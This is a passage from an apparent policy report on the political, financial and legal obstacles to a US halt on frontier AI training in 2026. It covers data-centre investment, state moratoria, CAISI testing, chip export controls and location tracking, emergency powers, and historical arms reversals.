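Leading Democrats favour regulation. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that in August likely contenders for the party's 2028 nomination avoided taking a position on Sanders's call for a pause. After the heads of the AI companies asked for a slowdown in September, the same politicians hurried to respond, according to Colvin's *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026).

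Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an order on AI safety in September and said the same day that Washington "needs to do its job". Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania conceded in a speech about his state's efforts that states could do only so much. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). None of these steps would limit how capable a model may become.

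Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said at a rally in September that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs" and "lead the world toward an AI treaty". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wants an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards". A halt would need inspectors and a treaty, but so would much weaker rules. Neither man has said that development should stop.

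Among Republicans, Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio both helped make the current policy, Vance with his Paris speech and Rubio by signing the AI Action Plan. Either man could change his mind, but he would have to repudiate his own record to propose a halt. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) finds clear dividing lines between the front-runners. A poll in the same series by the news outlet Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

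If the closed-window reading is right, the leading Democrats should be rejecting a halt as firmly as Trump does. Instead, they have mostly avoided the question, and one has called for a treaty. This is only modest evidence for the temporary reading, because politicians in opposition can call for a treaty without having to negotiate it or accept its downsides.

Politicians' caution about banning superintelligence may not last. When Sanders first backed a moratorium on data centres in late 2025, most Democrats asked about it rejected the idea. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum were calling for pauses in their own states. Angry local voters had pushed them to do so, but superintelligence does not yet have a similar group of voters demanding action. Sanders is 85, so another candidate would probably have to take up his proposed ban in 2028.

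## Data centres, energy and investment as obstacles to a halt

The data centres that angered voters in November are the visible part of an investment boom. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings, chips and other lasting assets in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly count of their capital spending (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Such sums may have created lock-in, where past choices make it much harder to change course. Politicians may refuse to write off what companies have already spent. Companies have signed long contracts for chips and power. Owners, lenders and workers would lose income under a halt, and economic growth and share prices now depend on AI. These obstacles vary widely in strength, and most would be much smaller under a halt on training than under a shutdown of all AI.

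### Money already spent

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and have spent over $2 trillion in their history. AI accounts for only part of this. Amazon's cloud business, for example, spent $51 billion of the company's $79 billion that quarter, and the rest included spending on warehouses.

Data centre owners have a real reason to object to a halt if it would reduce their expected income, but money already spent is no reason to continue, because it is gone whether or not the government imposes a halt. Suppose a data centre can earn $1 billion a year from existing AI models, or $3 billion if its owner may also train new ones. A halt then costs the owner $2 billion a year, whether the building cost $5 billion or $50 billion.

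Past spending does affect the decision in one legitimate way. A company that already owns its chips has to pay for little more than electricity and staff for its next training run, so it gives up more profit by stopping than it would have before it bought them.

Politicians may still find a write-off hard to accept, since the loss is visible and voters will know whom to blame. State politics offers a hint of this. According to Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, the governors elected in November on promises to pause data centres were mostly talking about new construction, so the 56.7 gigawatts (GW) already under construction nationwide are less exposed. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The governors may be sparing half-built projects for legal reasons, though, as much as from reluctance to waste money.

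AI hardware also ages quickly. Google spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. If purchases stopped now, most of today's chips would be near the end of their useful lives by 2032, and this part of the lock-in would fade by itself. But purchases are growing, and Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". A president who takes office in January 2029 will probably face owners with much more to lose than today.

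### Contracts for chips and power

At the end of September Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases yet to begin. Anthropic, which is far smaller, disclosed about $895 billion of future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Anthropic rents computing power from Google, which must buy chips and electricity to provide it, so adding the two companies' totals would count some of the same capacity twice.

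A halt would leave some companies or their investors with large losses. If Anthropic had to keep paying for compute it could no longer use for training, its shareholders would bear the loss. If its contracts released it when the law changed, the loss would pass to the cloud companies and then to their suppliers. Whoever bore it would have a strong reason to sue the government or lobby for compensation. The sums are large enough that a president would probably want Congress to settle who bears the loss in the same law that imposed the halt.

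Electricity contracts look like less of an obstacle. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and in 2025 Meta signed a similar deal for a reactor at Clinton, Illinois. The two deals cover about 2 GW. During a halt, data centres that served existing models would still need much of this power, and the companies could sell the rest much more easily than they could resell thousands of specialised AI chips.

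The greater risk is that utilities build power plants for data centres that never open, and households end up paying for the plants. Georgia's Public Service Commission sets the terms on which the state's main utility supplies data centres, so it helps decide how much of that risk developers carry. Strict terms would protect households and reduce the harm from a later halt.

### Owners, lenders and workers

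Technology companies make up more than half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting* (Stock and Thornton, 2026). Anyone whose pension follows that index therefore has money invested in the AI boom, including people who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

Lenders have more at stake than they did a year ago because the companies can no longer pay for everything out of profits. Over the past twelve months the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capital spending, down 70% from a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the latest quarter. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related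 bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026) reports that the Bank had already put AI debt at about $450 billion for the year by 1 October. This figure is presumably higher because it covers more kinds of borrower.

Relatively few workers depend on the boom. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 0.2% of American jobs, and most construction jobs end when the building is finished. But electricians and other building workers are well organised and have influence in the Democratic Party. The incoming Democratic governors of Texas and Ohio both want data centres to use union labour. If they succeed, a halt on AI under a future Democratic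 president might threaten the jobs of the party's own supporters.

### What a halt would cost one developer

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much less a company would lose under a halt that let it keep selling existing models than under a shutdown of all AI. According to the Fortune report on its filing, the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, so its operating costs were about $17.6 billion. The rest of the example depends on assumptions:

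- Compute costs $12 billion a quarter and everything else costs $5.6 billion.
- Half the compute is for training and research, and half is for serving customers.
- Customers keep paying the same amount for existing models during the first few months of a halt.

| Per quarter | No halt | Halt on new training | Shutdown of all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $17 billion | $0 |
| Operating result if the company can give up compute it doesn't need | –$0.6 billion | +$5.4 billion | –$5.6 billion |
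| Operating result if it must pay for all its compute | –$0.6 billion | –$0.6 billion | –$17.6 billion |

On these assumptions, the company would keep all of its present revenue under a halt and lose all of it under a shutdown. A halt might even make the company profitable, because training new models costs a lot and brings in nothing until customers pay for them. If training used only a quarter of the compute, the halt would save up to $3 billion instead of $6 billion, but revenue would be the same. The company could also use the spare chips to serve more customers, if there were enough demand for the existing models.

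The weakest assumption is that customers would keep paying the same. Under an international halt, no competitor could attract them by releasing a better model, but companies with similar models might cut their prices. If the United States stopped alone, customers could start moving to Chinese models within a year.

Anthropic's largest loss from a halt would be its growth, because it signed its contracts expecting to become much larger. Its third-quarter revenue, annualised, is $68 billion, so its commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. If we also assume that the commitments are spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, more than the company now earns.

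Suppose that without a halt Anthropic's annual revenue would quadruple to $272 billion by 2029, and that half the increase would come from wider use of models that already exist. A halt would then cut its 2029 revenue by $102 billion, a little over a third, to $170 billion. A shutdown would cost it the whole $272 billion. If existing models accounted for only a tenth of the increase, revenue under a halt would reach $88 billion, and the company could not cover its commitments.

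Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. The AI Action Plan's claim that slow adoption is the main bottleneck points towards the higher one. So do Amazon's and Google's latest results, which, by Fitzgerald's count, never mention superintelligence. Both companies justified their spending by demand for computing services, and Amazon said its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That forecast may still assume that AI developers will keep supplying better models.

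Anthropic's shareholders expect the company to grow. When it went public on 19 November, it was valued at about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 26 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Even if Anthropic kept every customer, a halt could wipe out much of this value, so the owners would oppose it much more strongly than the company's current income would suggest.

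### Economic growth and the sell-off of 5 November

"AI investment has supported global growth", according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). In the third quarter, the four big spenders invested about $96 billion more than a year earlier, which is about 1.2% of American output for the quarter. AI's contribution to American growth could be well below that, because companies import many of their chips and build some data centres abroad, though investment by smaller companies adds to it. Even half that would be a large contribution in an economy that usually grows by 2% or 3% a year.

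A halt would not remove all this investment, since companies would still want some new capacity to serve existing models. Investors would also put some of the money to other uses. The Bank of England thinks AI's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, so lower demand could make borrowing cheaper for governments, households and other businesses. But share prices would fall on the first day, while these benefits would come slowly.

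This happened on a smaller scale after the midterm elections. Shares rose on Wednesday 4 November, but the rally was brief (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). On Thursday the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, its worst day since Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025. The hundred largest companies on the exchange lost about $2.5 trillion in value, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

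Investors were reacting to the prospect of slower construction, not to a halt. Smith links the fall to the Democrats' coming control of Congress, but a strategist quoted by Reuters blamed the new governors and their plans for data centres. The losses fit the strategist's explanation better, because shares in companies that sell equipment for new data centres fell much more than shares in companies that already own many of them. The chipmakers AMD and NVIDIA fell 17% and 9%, while Amazon and Google's parent company each fell only 2.2%.

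A halt on training might divide the industry in a similar way, with NVIDIA as its fiercest opponent and the cloud companies somewhat less hostile. The comparison is imperfect because a pause in construction makes existing data centres scarcer and more valuable, whereas a halt on training would free up a lot of computing power and lower rents. The election also caused only part of the fall in share prices, which were already weak because of higher interest rates and doubts about whether AI would pay off.

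For a president considering a halt, the speed of the market reaction matters as much as its size. In April 2025 Trump suspended many of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, once share and bond prices had dropped. A halt would probably cause a larger fall in prices than the promises of a few governors did, and the president would have to keep it in place while voters' pensions lost value. Keeping it in place would be easier after a disaster that had already brought AI shares down.

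### Would a crash help?

Supporters of a halt might hope that falling share prices will weaken the industry first. The weakest companies are the "neoclouds", which borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. The share price of CoreWeave, one of the largest, fell by at least half in the month before 5 November. By that day, insuring $10 million of its debt against default cost almost $1.3 million a year.

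The Bank of England warned on 26 November that the financing of AI had become "complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. "Circular" refers to arrangements like Amazon and Google investing in Anthropic, which then pays both for computing power. According to Morningstar, the Bank also estimates that the largest cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. If investors lowered their expectations of AI income, some of these companies might have trouble meeting their obligations.

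A crash would reduce the income that owners expect from AI, and therefore what they could lose from a halt. It would also leave the industry with less money for new training runs and election campaigns. But a president facing a recession and a wave of defaults might subsidise data centres to save jobs and banks, and would not want a halt to make things worse. The Bank's warning supports both sides, because the financial system has become more vulnerable to a halt, but the boom may also end without one.

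Investors have so far kept investing. The November falls had little effect on other markets, according to the Bank. On 5 November some analysts wondered whether the rout would delay Anthropic's share sale, but two weeks later the company completed the largest share sale on record. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes the analyst Dan Ives as expecting the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027 even after the election. However, Ives moved his forecast for the peak in spending growth from 2028 or 2029 to 2027. If he is right, the money at stake will still be rising, but more slowly, when the next president takes office.

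### What the federal government has added

Private companies are paying for most of the data centre boom, and Washington has mainly tried to remove obstacles. Trump's permitting order, Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, covers projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It directs agencies to look for exemptions from environmental review and to offer loans, grants and tax incentives. It also opens federal land to developers. The Energy Department's first four sites are in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and none had a finished data centre by late August 2026.

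The energy measures go beyond AI. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office. In May 2025 he told the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactor licences within 18 months, and his energy secretary began using emergency powers to keep old coal plants open past their closing dates. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked federal regulators to write rules for connecting very large users to the grid faster.

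Few of these measures would bind a later president, who could revoke the permitting order in a day. No large reactor licensed under the new deadline is likely to be running by January 2029. Tax law may last longer, because only Congress can change it. The budget act of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. An administration that wanted to reduce lock-in without limiting AI models could start by asking Congress to end this deduction for AI chips.

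On balance, federal policy has added modestly to the data-centre investment that makes a halt harder. Companies would have built most of these data centres under Biden's policies too, so the investment would be an obstacle for any president who wanted a halt. The serious attempts to slow construction in 2026 came from below the federal level.

### Towns and states that want a pause

Local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. That nearly matched the total for all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter. Many of these projects were delayed rather than blocked, and developers may eventually build the same capacity there or elsewhere.

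States then began to act. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, ordered the first statewide moratorium on new data centres, which covers those that need more than 50 MW, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). It lasts up to a year while officials study the effects on electricity, water and air, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). In August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new grid approvals and state permits, so governors of both parties have now ordered pauses.

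In November, voters in thirteen states decided directly on data centre measures. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives an early count. Stock and Thornton later counted 46 restrictive measures that had passed or were about to pass, at least 17 of them outright bans on large sites. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that all ten Ohio towns and villages that voted on proposals backed by the campaign group Conserve Ohio approved them, several by more than 70%.

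Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Thomas calculates that they contain 158.6 GW of planned data centres, or 41% of the national total. Three states account for most of it:

| State | Planned capacity | What the incoming governor wants | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 88.4 GW | A moratorium until the legislature passes protections for Texans | Republicans control the state Senate, 19 to 12 |
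| Ohio | 21.9 GW | A moratorium until developers accept conditions, including paying all their utility costs | Republicans control both chambers |
| Georgia | 20.2 GW | A pause on all new construction | Democrats have won a majority on the utility commission |

The Texas pause could last the longest. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, called for an "immediate moratorium" during her campaign. She wants it to last until the legislature acts. If she and the Republican senators cannot agree on new rules, the pause could continue.

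These governors have only promised pauses, though, and most would lift them once new rules were in place. Analysts at the bank UBS think about 30% of the capacity due to open in 2028 could be at risk. Ives is less worried, expecting at least 10% of planned AI data centres to disappear and up to 20% to face long delays. Either result would slow the growth of compute without capping the size of any training run. A developer short of capacity could also move chips from serving customers to training.

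Residents who resist data centres may not share the concerns of alignment pessimists. Hinojosa complained that data centres were "guzzling up all our water, guzzling up all our electricity". A developer can answer that complaint by building its own power supply and recycling its water, and the residents may then accept the project. Alignment pessimists would still object, because their concern is the AI that the data centre would help develop.

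Still, candidates in Texas, Georgia and Ohio promised to obstruct some of the AI industry's largest projects and won. Their wins count against the closed-window reading, on which the money invested in AI should stop any politician from obstructing the industry. A president would find it harder to do the same, because much of a data centre's economic benefit goes to shareholders elsewhere, while the noise and the power lines stay in the state, and a president answers to those shareholders too.

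### Large sites are easy to find

The size of the boom would also make a halt easier to enforce. Permits, a substation or its own gas plant, and hundreds of construction workers are all needed to build a data centre that uses as much power as a city. Cleanview, the market research company where Thomas works, sells a database that tracks thousands of such projects. If a private company can list most of the country's large sites, federal inspectors should have little trouble finding them.

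A state moratorium on large data centres would not cover small sites. One H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so New York's 50-megawatt threshold corresponds to roughly 36,000 chips. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of sites with 16 or more chips. Sixteen chips use about as much power as a handful of homes with the heating on, so neighbours would not notice them, and inspectors would need chip sales records to find them.

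Local resistance could also make inspection harder by pushing data centres abroad. The day after the election, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every large cloud company was now considering sites abroad, according to Oreskovic. If they build there, American officials would have to ask other governments for access to data centres they could otherwise have inspected under their own laws.

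## Federal offices and powers that could serve a halt

A halt would require officials to find large data centres, know what each site is training, test models, inspect buildings, order companies to stop, punish those that carried on, and watch what other countries were doing. In late 2026 the federal government can do each of these to some extent, but most of its legal power over AI concerns exports.

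| Task | What the government has | Main gap | Change since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know where the chips are | Export licences and smuggling investigations | No register of chips inside the United States | Duty to report the largest clusters ended |
| Know who trains what | Voluntary notice from some developers | No federal duty to report a training run | Duty to report the largest runs ended |
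| Test models | CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) | Developers may refuse | More agreements with developers, fewer published results |
| Inspect sites | Officers who check foreign buyers of American goods | No right to enter a data centre to check on training | More officers abroad |
| Order a stop | Export controls and two emergency laws | No law written for stopping training | Export controls used on an American model |
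| Punish evasion | Fines and prison for export violations | No training limit to violate | Much larger fines |
| Watch foreign programmes | Intelligence agencies | Small or hidden sites | Agencies told to collect more |

### CAISI and the testing of models

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it and directed it towards national security risks and foreign AI.

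The office cannot require developers to submit models, so it tests only those they agree to provide. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them to fit Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026, and Meta was not among the five signatories.

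By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can find capabilities the safeguards would block. Experts from other agencies take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified facilities. A government deciding whether to start or end a halt would want this kind of access. But the testers mostly see a model after its developer has trained it, and a halt would have to stop the training.

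CAISI has very little money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year, and a loan from a federal technology fund brought the total to about $15 million, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. By its third-quarter accounts, Anthropic spends $10 million roughly every 75 minutes. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people even if CAISI bought no computing power.

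The administration asked Congress for $27 million to fund CAISI in 2027. That would cover the minimal version of the office that IFP describes, but IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns to it. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the figure is close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June the House Science Committee approved his bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would make the office harder for a later president to abolish.

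The US center for AI safety has had unstable leadership. The director hired in April lost the job within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Two former officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. The same arrangement might help a president who wanted a halt, because the testers' warnings would reach him sooner.

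CAISI has also stopped publishing its test results. It had published studies of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. In June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had orders to stop. His letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible, partly because its work had exposed weaknesses in Chinese models. In October the company Scale published a test of chemical risks that it had developed with CAISI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026); CAISSI is the acronym of CAISI's newest name). Researchers can use the test, but it doesn't tell the public how a particular model performed. Voters and members of Congress would find it easier to support a halt if they had seen the government's own evidence of danger.

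### The export-control bureau

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handled the June controls on Anthropic, comes closer than any other federal office to policing AI chips. Its licensing work has worsened since 2024, but its enforcement arm has grown.

The bureau as a whole has lost 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. Kessler, who runs it, reportedly insists on examining nearly every licence application himself. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained in a July 2026 letter that the average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. She also wrote that the bureau had added no names to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, since October 2025, after adding 465 in 2023. Warren is a critic of the administration,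 but she took several of these figures from the bureau's own reports and notices.

The enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 247 positions in mid-2025, according to a government audit described in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). It had 299 a year later, though some of these may be vacant. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that the bureau had raised its penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The totals depend heavily on a few big cases, such as a $252 million settlement with the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials.

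Kessler still described his enforcement staff as "spread too thin". He asked Congress for 669 enforcement positions and for 65 officials abroad instead of 25. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that the whole bureau requested $450 million for 2027, nearly double the $235 million it received for 2026. So the administration wants a larger enforcement arm, even though it has let the bureau lose a fifth of its people. It also wants the bureau to do more work outside enforcement, including the investigations behind Trump's tariffs.

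These agents could help enforce a halt. They already trace chips through shell companies and false paperwork, and this year they helped bring charges over a scheme to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers through Southeast Asia. Under the 1998 law on chemical weapons, the bureau's staff also accompany international inspectors through private American chemical plants. Inspecting data centres would require many more escorts with different training, but the bureau is familiar with the legal and practical problems (trade secrets, notice, who may enter which room).

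### Finding the chips

Biden's AI order required companies to report the location and computing power of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵, so the rule covered sites with roughly 100,000 or more of them. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of sites with at least 16. When Trump revoked the order, he ended a register that would have listed only the largest sites but would have given inspectors a place to start.

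The government learns where chips are abroad mainly through export licensing. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, the Biden administration issued the "AI Diffusion Rule" in January 2025, sorting countries into three tiers with different licensing requirements. The Trump administration dropped the rule and, by July 2026, had not replaced it. According to Warren's letter, the bureau has also given G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, access to advanced AI chips without licences. Such exemptions may help American sales, but they leave the government with fewer records. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) complained about the chips that "we have no idea where they go."

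Dorsey supports the Chip Security Act, the location-tracking measure that Congress may pass with the defence bill. The simplest way to locate a chip is to have a server in a known place send it a coded question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away (300,000 kilometres a second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2). A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

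This would help a halt only with the first task, because the check shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is calculating. It would apply to exported chips, so a halt would need another rule for chips in the United States. A chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or stolen, and someone has to check in person.

The bill may also lead to a way to check what chips are being used for, which is closer to what a halt needs. It would require officials to study other security methods, including "workload verification", within a year of its passage, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Scher and colleagues propose a form of this, in which inspectors first establish whether a chip is running an existing model or training a new one. If the study found a reliable way to do this remotely, a halt would need far fewer inspectors on site.

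However, the bill's sponsors have been careful not to give the government a remote off switch. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill may not be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The fund is the political arm of a group best known for a 2023 warning about extinction from AI. Yet it promotes the bill by arguing that location checks would let American companies export more chips and keep American AI dominant. This may be the best way to win votes in this Congress, but more exports would make a halt harder.

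In May the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Scher and colleagues also want to rely on whistleblowers, along with sales records, electricity use and surprise inspections. A reward scheme would be easy to extend to secret training runs, and it might work well because even a small project needs engineers who know what they are building.

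### Laboratories and intelligence agencies

The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories, three of which design and maintain nuclear weapons. Their scientists can test whether an AI model reveals weapons secrets, which a company cannot do properly because its staff are not allowed to know the secrets. The department has worked with Anthropic on such tests since 2024. The laboratories have also spent decades developing seals, sensors and other equipment for checking compliance with nuclear agreements, and some of that work could apply to chips.

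But the laboratories also build AI. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to combine their supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. One of the supercomputers, El Capitan in California, has more than 40,000 advanced chips. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would monitor it, so the department would both conduct inspections and be subject to them.

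The government is best prepared to detect foreign programmes. Its intelligence agencies have satellites, intercepted messages and informants, though these could still miss small sites. The agencies can do much less at home, because the law restricts spying on Americans. The FBI would have to search for hidden clusters in the United States, along with inspectors whose roles have not yet been created.

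Trump's June order gave the NSA a larger role in testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order provided no new money and that its voluntary tests will miss any developer that declines to take part. Because the tests measure only hacking, they would also miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at AI research, the skill that matters more to alignment pessimists.

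Three days after that order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It requires the systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but its main purpose is to get the most advanced models to as many national security staff as possible. The people best qualified to judge whether a frontier model is dangerous will therefore spend much of their time helping their agencies use these models.

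### Emergency powers

Export law can keep a model away from foreigners, as it did in June, but a president would need other legal authority to stop an American company from training one. In 1952, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would give the president some of the power needed for a halt. It lets him make companies fill defence contracts ahead of other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. In theory, he could allocate AI chips to approved uses and leave none for large training runs. But to control a material on the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, that national defence depends on it, and that the government cannot meet its needs without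 serious disruption. These conditions fit a shortage of chips for government projects, so using the act to stop companies from doing something the government thinks is dangerous would stretch the law a long way. The act's own criminal penalties are also limited to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and Congress has to renew most of the act every few years.

The act is more useful for obtaining information. Biden based his reporting rules on it, and a later president could restore them with a lower threshold, without a new law from Congress.

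The Defense Production Act might also solve the antitrust problem that Amodei complained about. A separate provision lets competitors make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits if the attorney general approves the agreement. Medical suppliers made such an agreement during the Covid pandemic. Trump could therefore have let the AI companies coordinate a slowdown in September if he had been willing to call it a matter of national defence.

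The current administration has treated the Defense Production Act as a way to get more AI. During the dispute over military uses of Claude in February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to invoke it to force Anthropic to supply models without the company's restrictions.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 has tougher penalties, up to 20 years in prison, but the president can use it only after declaring an emergency over an unusual danger that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. That would cover a Chinese company renting American chips, but the act is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model in Texas, even if some of the company's shareholders are foreign.

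The emergency powers act also exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok defeat Trump's first attempt to ban it in 2020. Lawyers would surely cite this exemption against any ban on publishing research or model weights. Courts have also become less willing to let presidents read the act broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it does not authorise tariffs.

Still, a weak legal argument can be enough for a short time, as it was in June. After a disaster, a president might be able to use one of these laws to stop large training runs for some weeks while Congress wrote a better one. He could not rely on either law to maintain a halt for years against companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

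### Can tools for a race be used to stop one?

Most of this capacity exists to beat China or to protect American computers from hackers. An optimist can reply that an office's purpose is easier to change than its skills. Commerce Secretary Lutnick changed CAISI's name and priorities in a single announcement, and it went on testing the same companies' models. A later secretary could reverse this as quickly. The investigators who look for chips smuggled to Shenzhen could also look for chips missing from a declared site in Virginia.

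If Congress were frightened enough to pass a halt, it would be unlikely to refuse a few hundred million dollars for inspectors. Experienced staff would be harder to find quickly, so the loss of staff at CAISI and the bureau is a more serious problem than their budgets.

The objection that CAISI depends on companies' goodwill is stronger. Companies give it models without safeguards partly because it cannot punish them for what it finds. If its findings could lead to a training run being shut down, companies would have reason to show it as little as possible. CAISI could then keep its access only if a law required it, and twenty years of voluntary testing would not produce that law. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still depend on tests by the companies or by evaluators they choose.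 For cars, by contrast, a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the results and sets the standards.

In the meantime, the expertise also helps the armed forces adopt AI, since tests show them which models are reliable enough to use. Each time they adopt a model, another group of officials wants the next version. The bureau's officials have a similar conflict. They must restrict chip exports while helping the administration sell more chips abroad.

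The existing offices would save a willing government perhaps a year or two of hiring and technical work, but they are not becoming regulators that could stop the industry. No federal office has the right to know about every large training run or to enter the building where one is happening. Those two powers matter more to a halt than the size of CAISI's budget.

Congress could require owners to register large chip clusters now, without waiting for a president who favours a halt. The MIRI draft would give governments 120 days to gather their chips into monitored sites, and without a register officials would spend much of that time working out who owned them. Congress could present registration as a measure against smuggling and theft, and most members who support the Chip Security Act could vote for it without changing their minds about the AI race.

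## Earlier US reversals on arms and technology

Federal offices built for an AI race could serve a halt only if a president changed course, as earlier presidents sometimes did on dangerous technologies. Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969. Ronald Reagan began his presidency with an arms build-up, but in 1987 he agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles and backed a treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer. However, the United States failed to bring atomic energy under international control in 1946, and Harry Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb in 1950 against the advice of his scientific advisers. The hydrogen bomb is the closest parallel to an AI halt because it is the only one of these five technologies that nobody had yet built.

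### Reagan and the missile treaty

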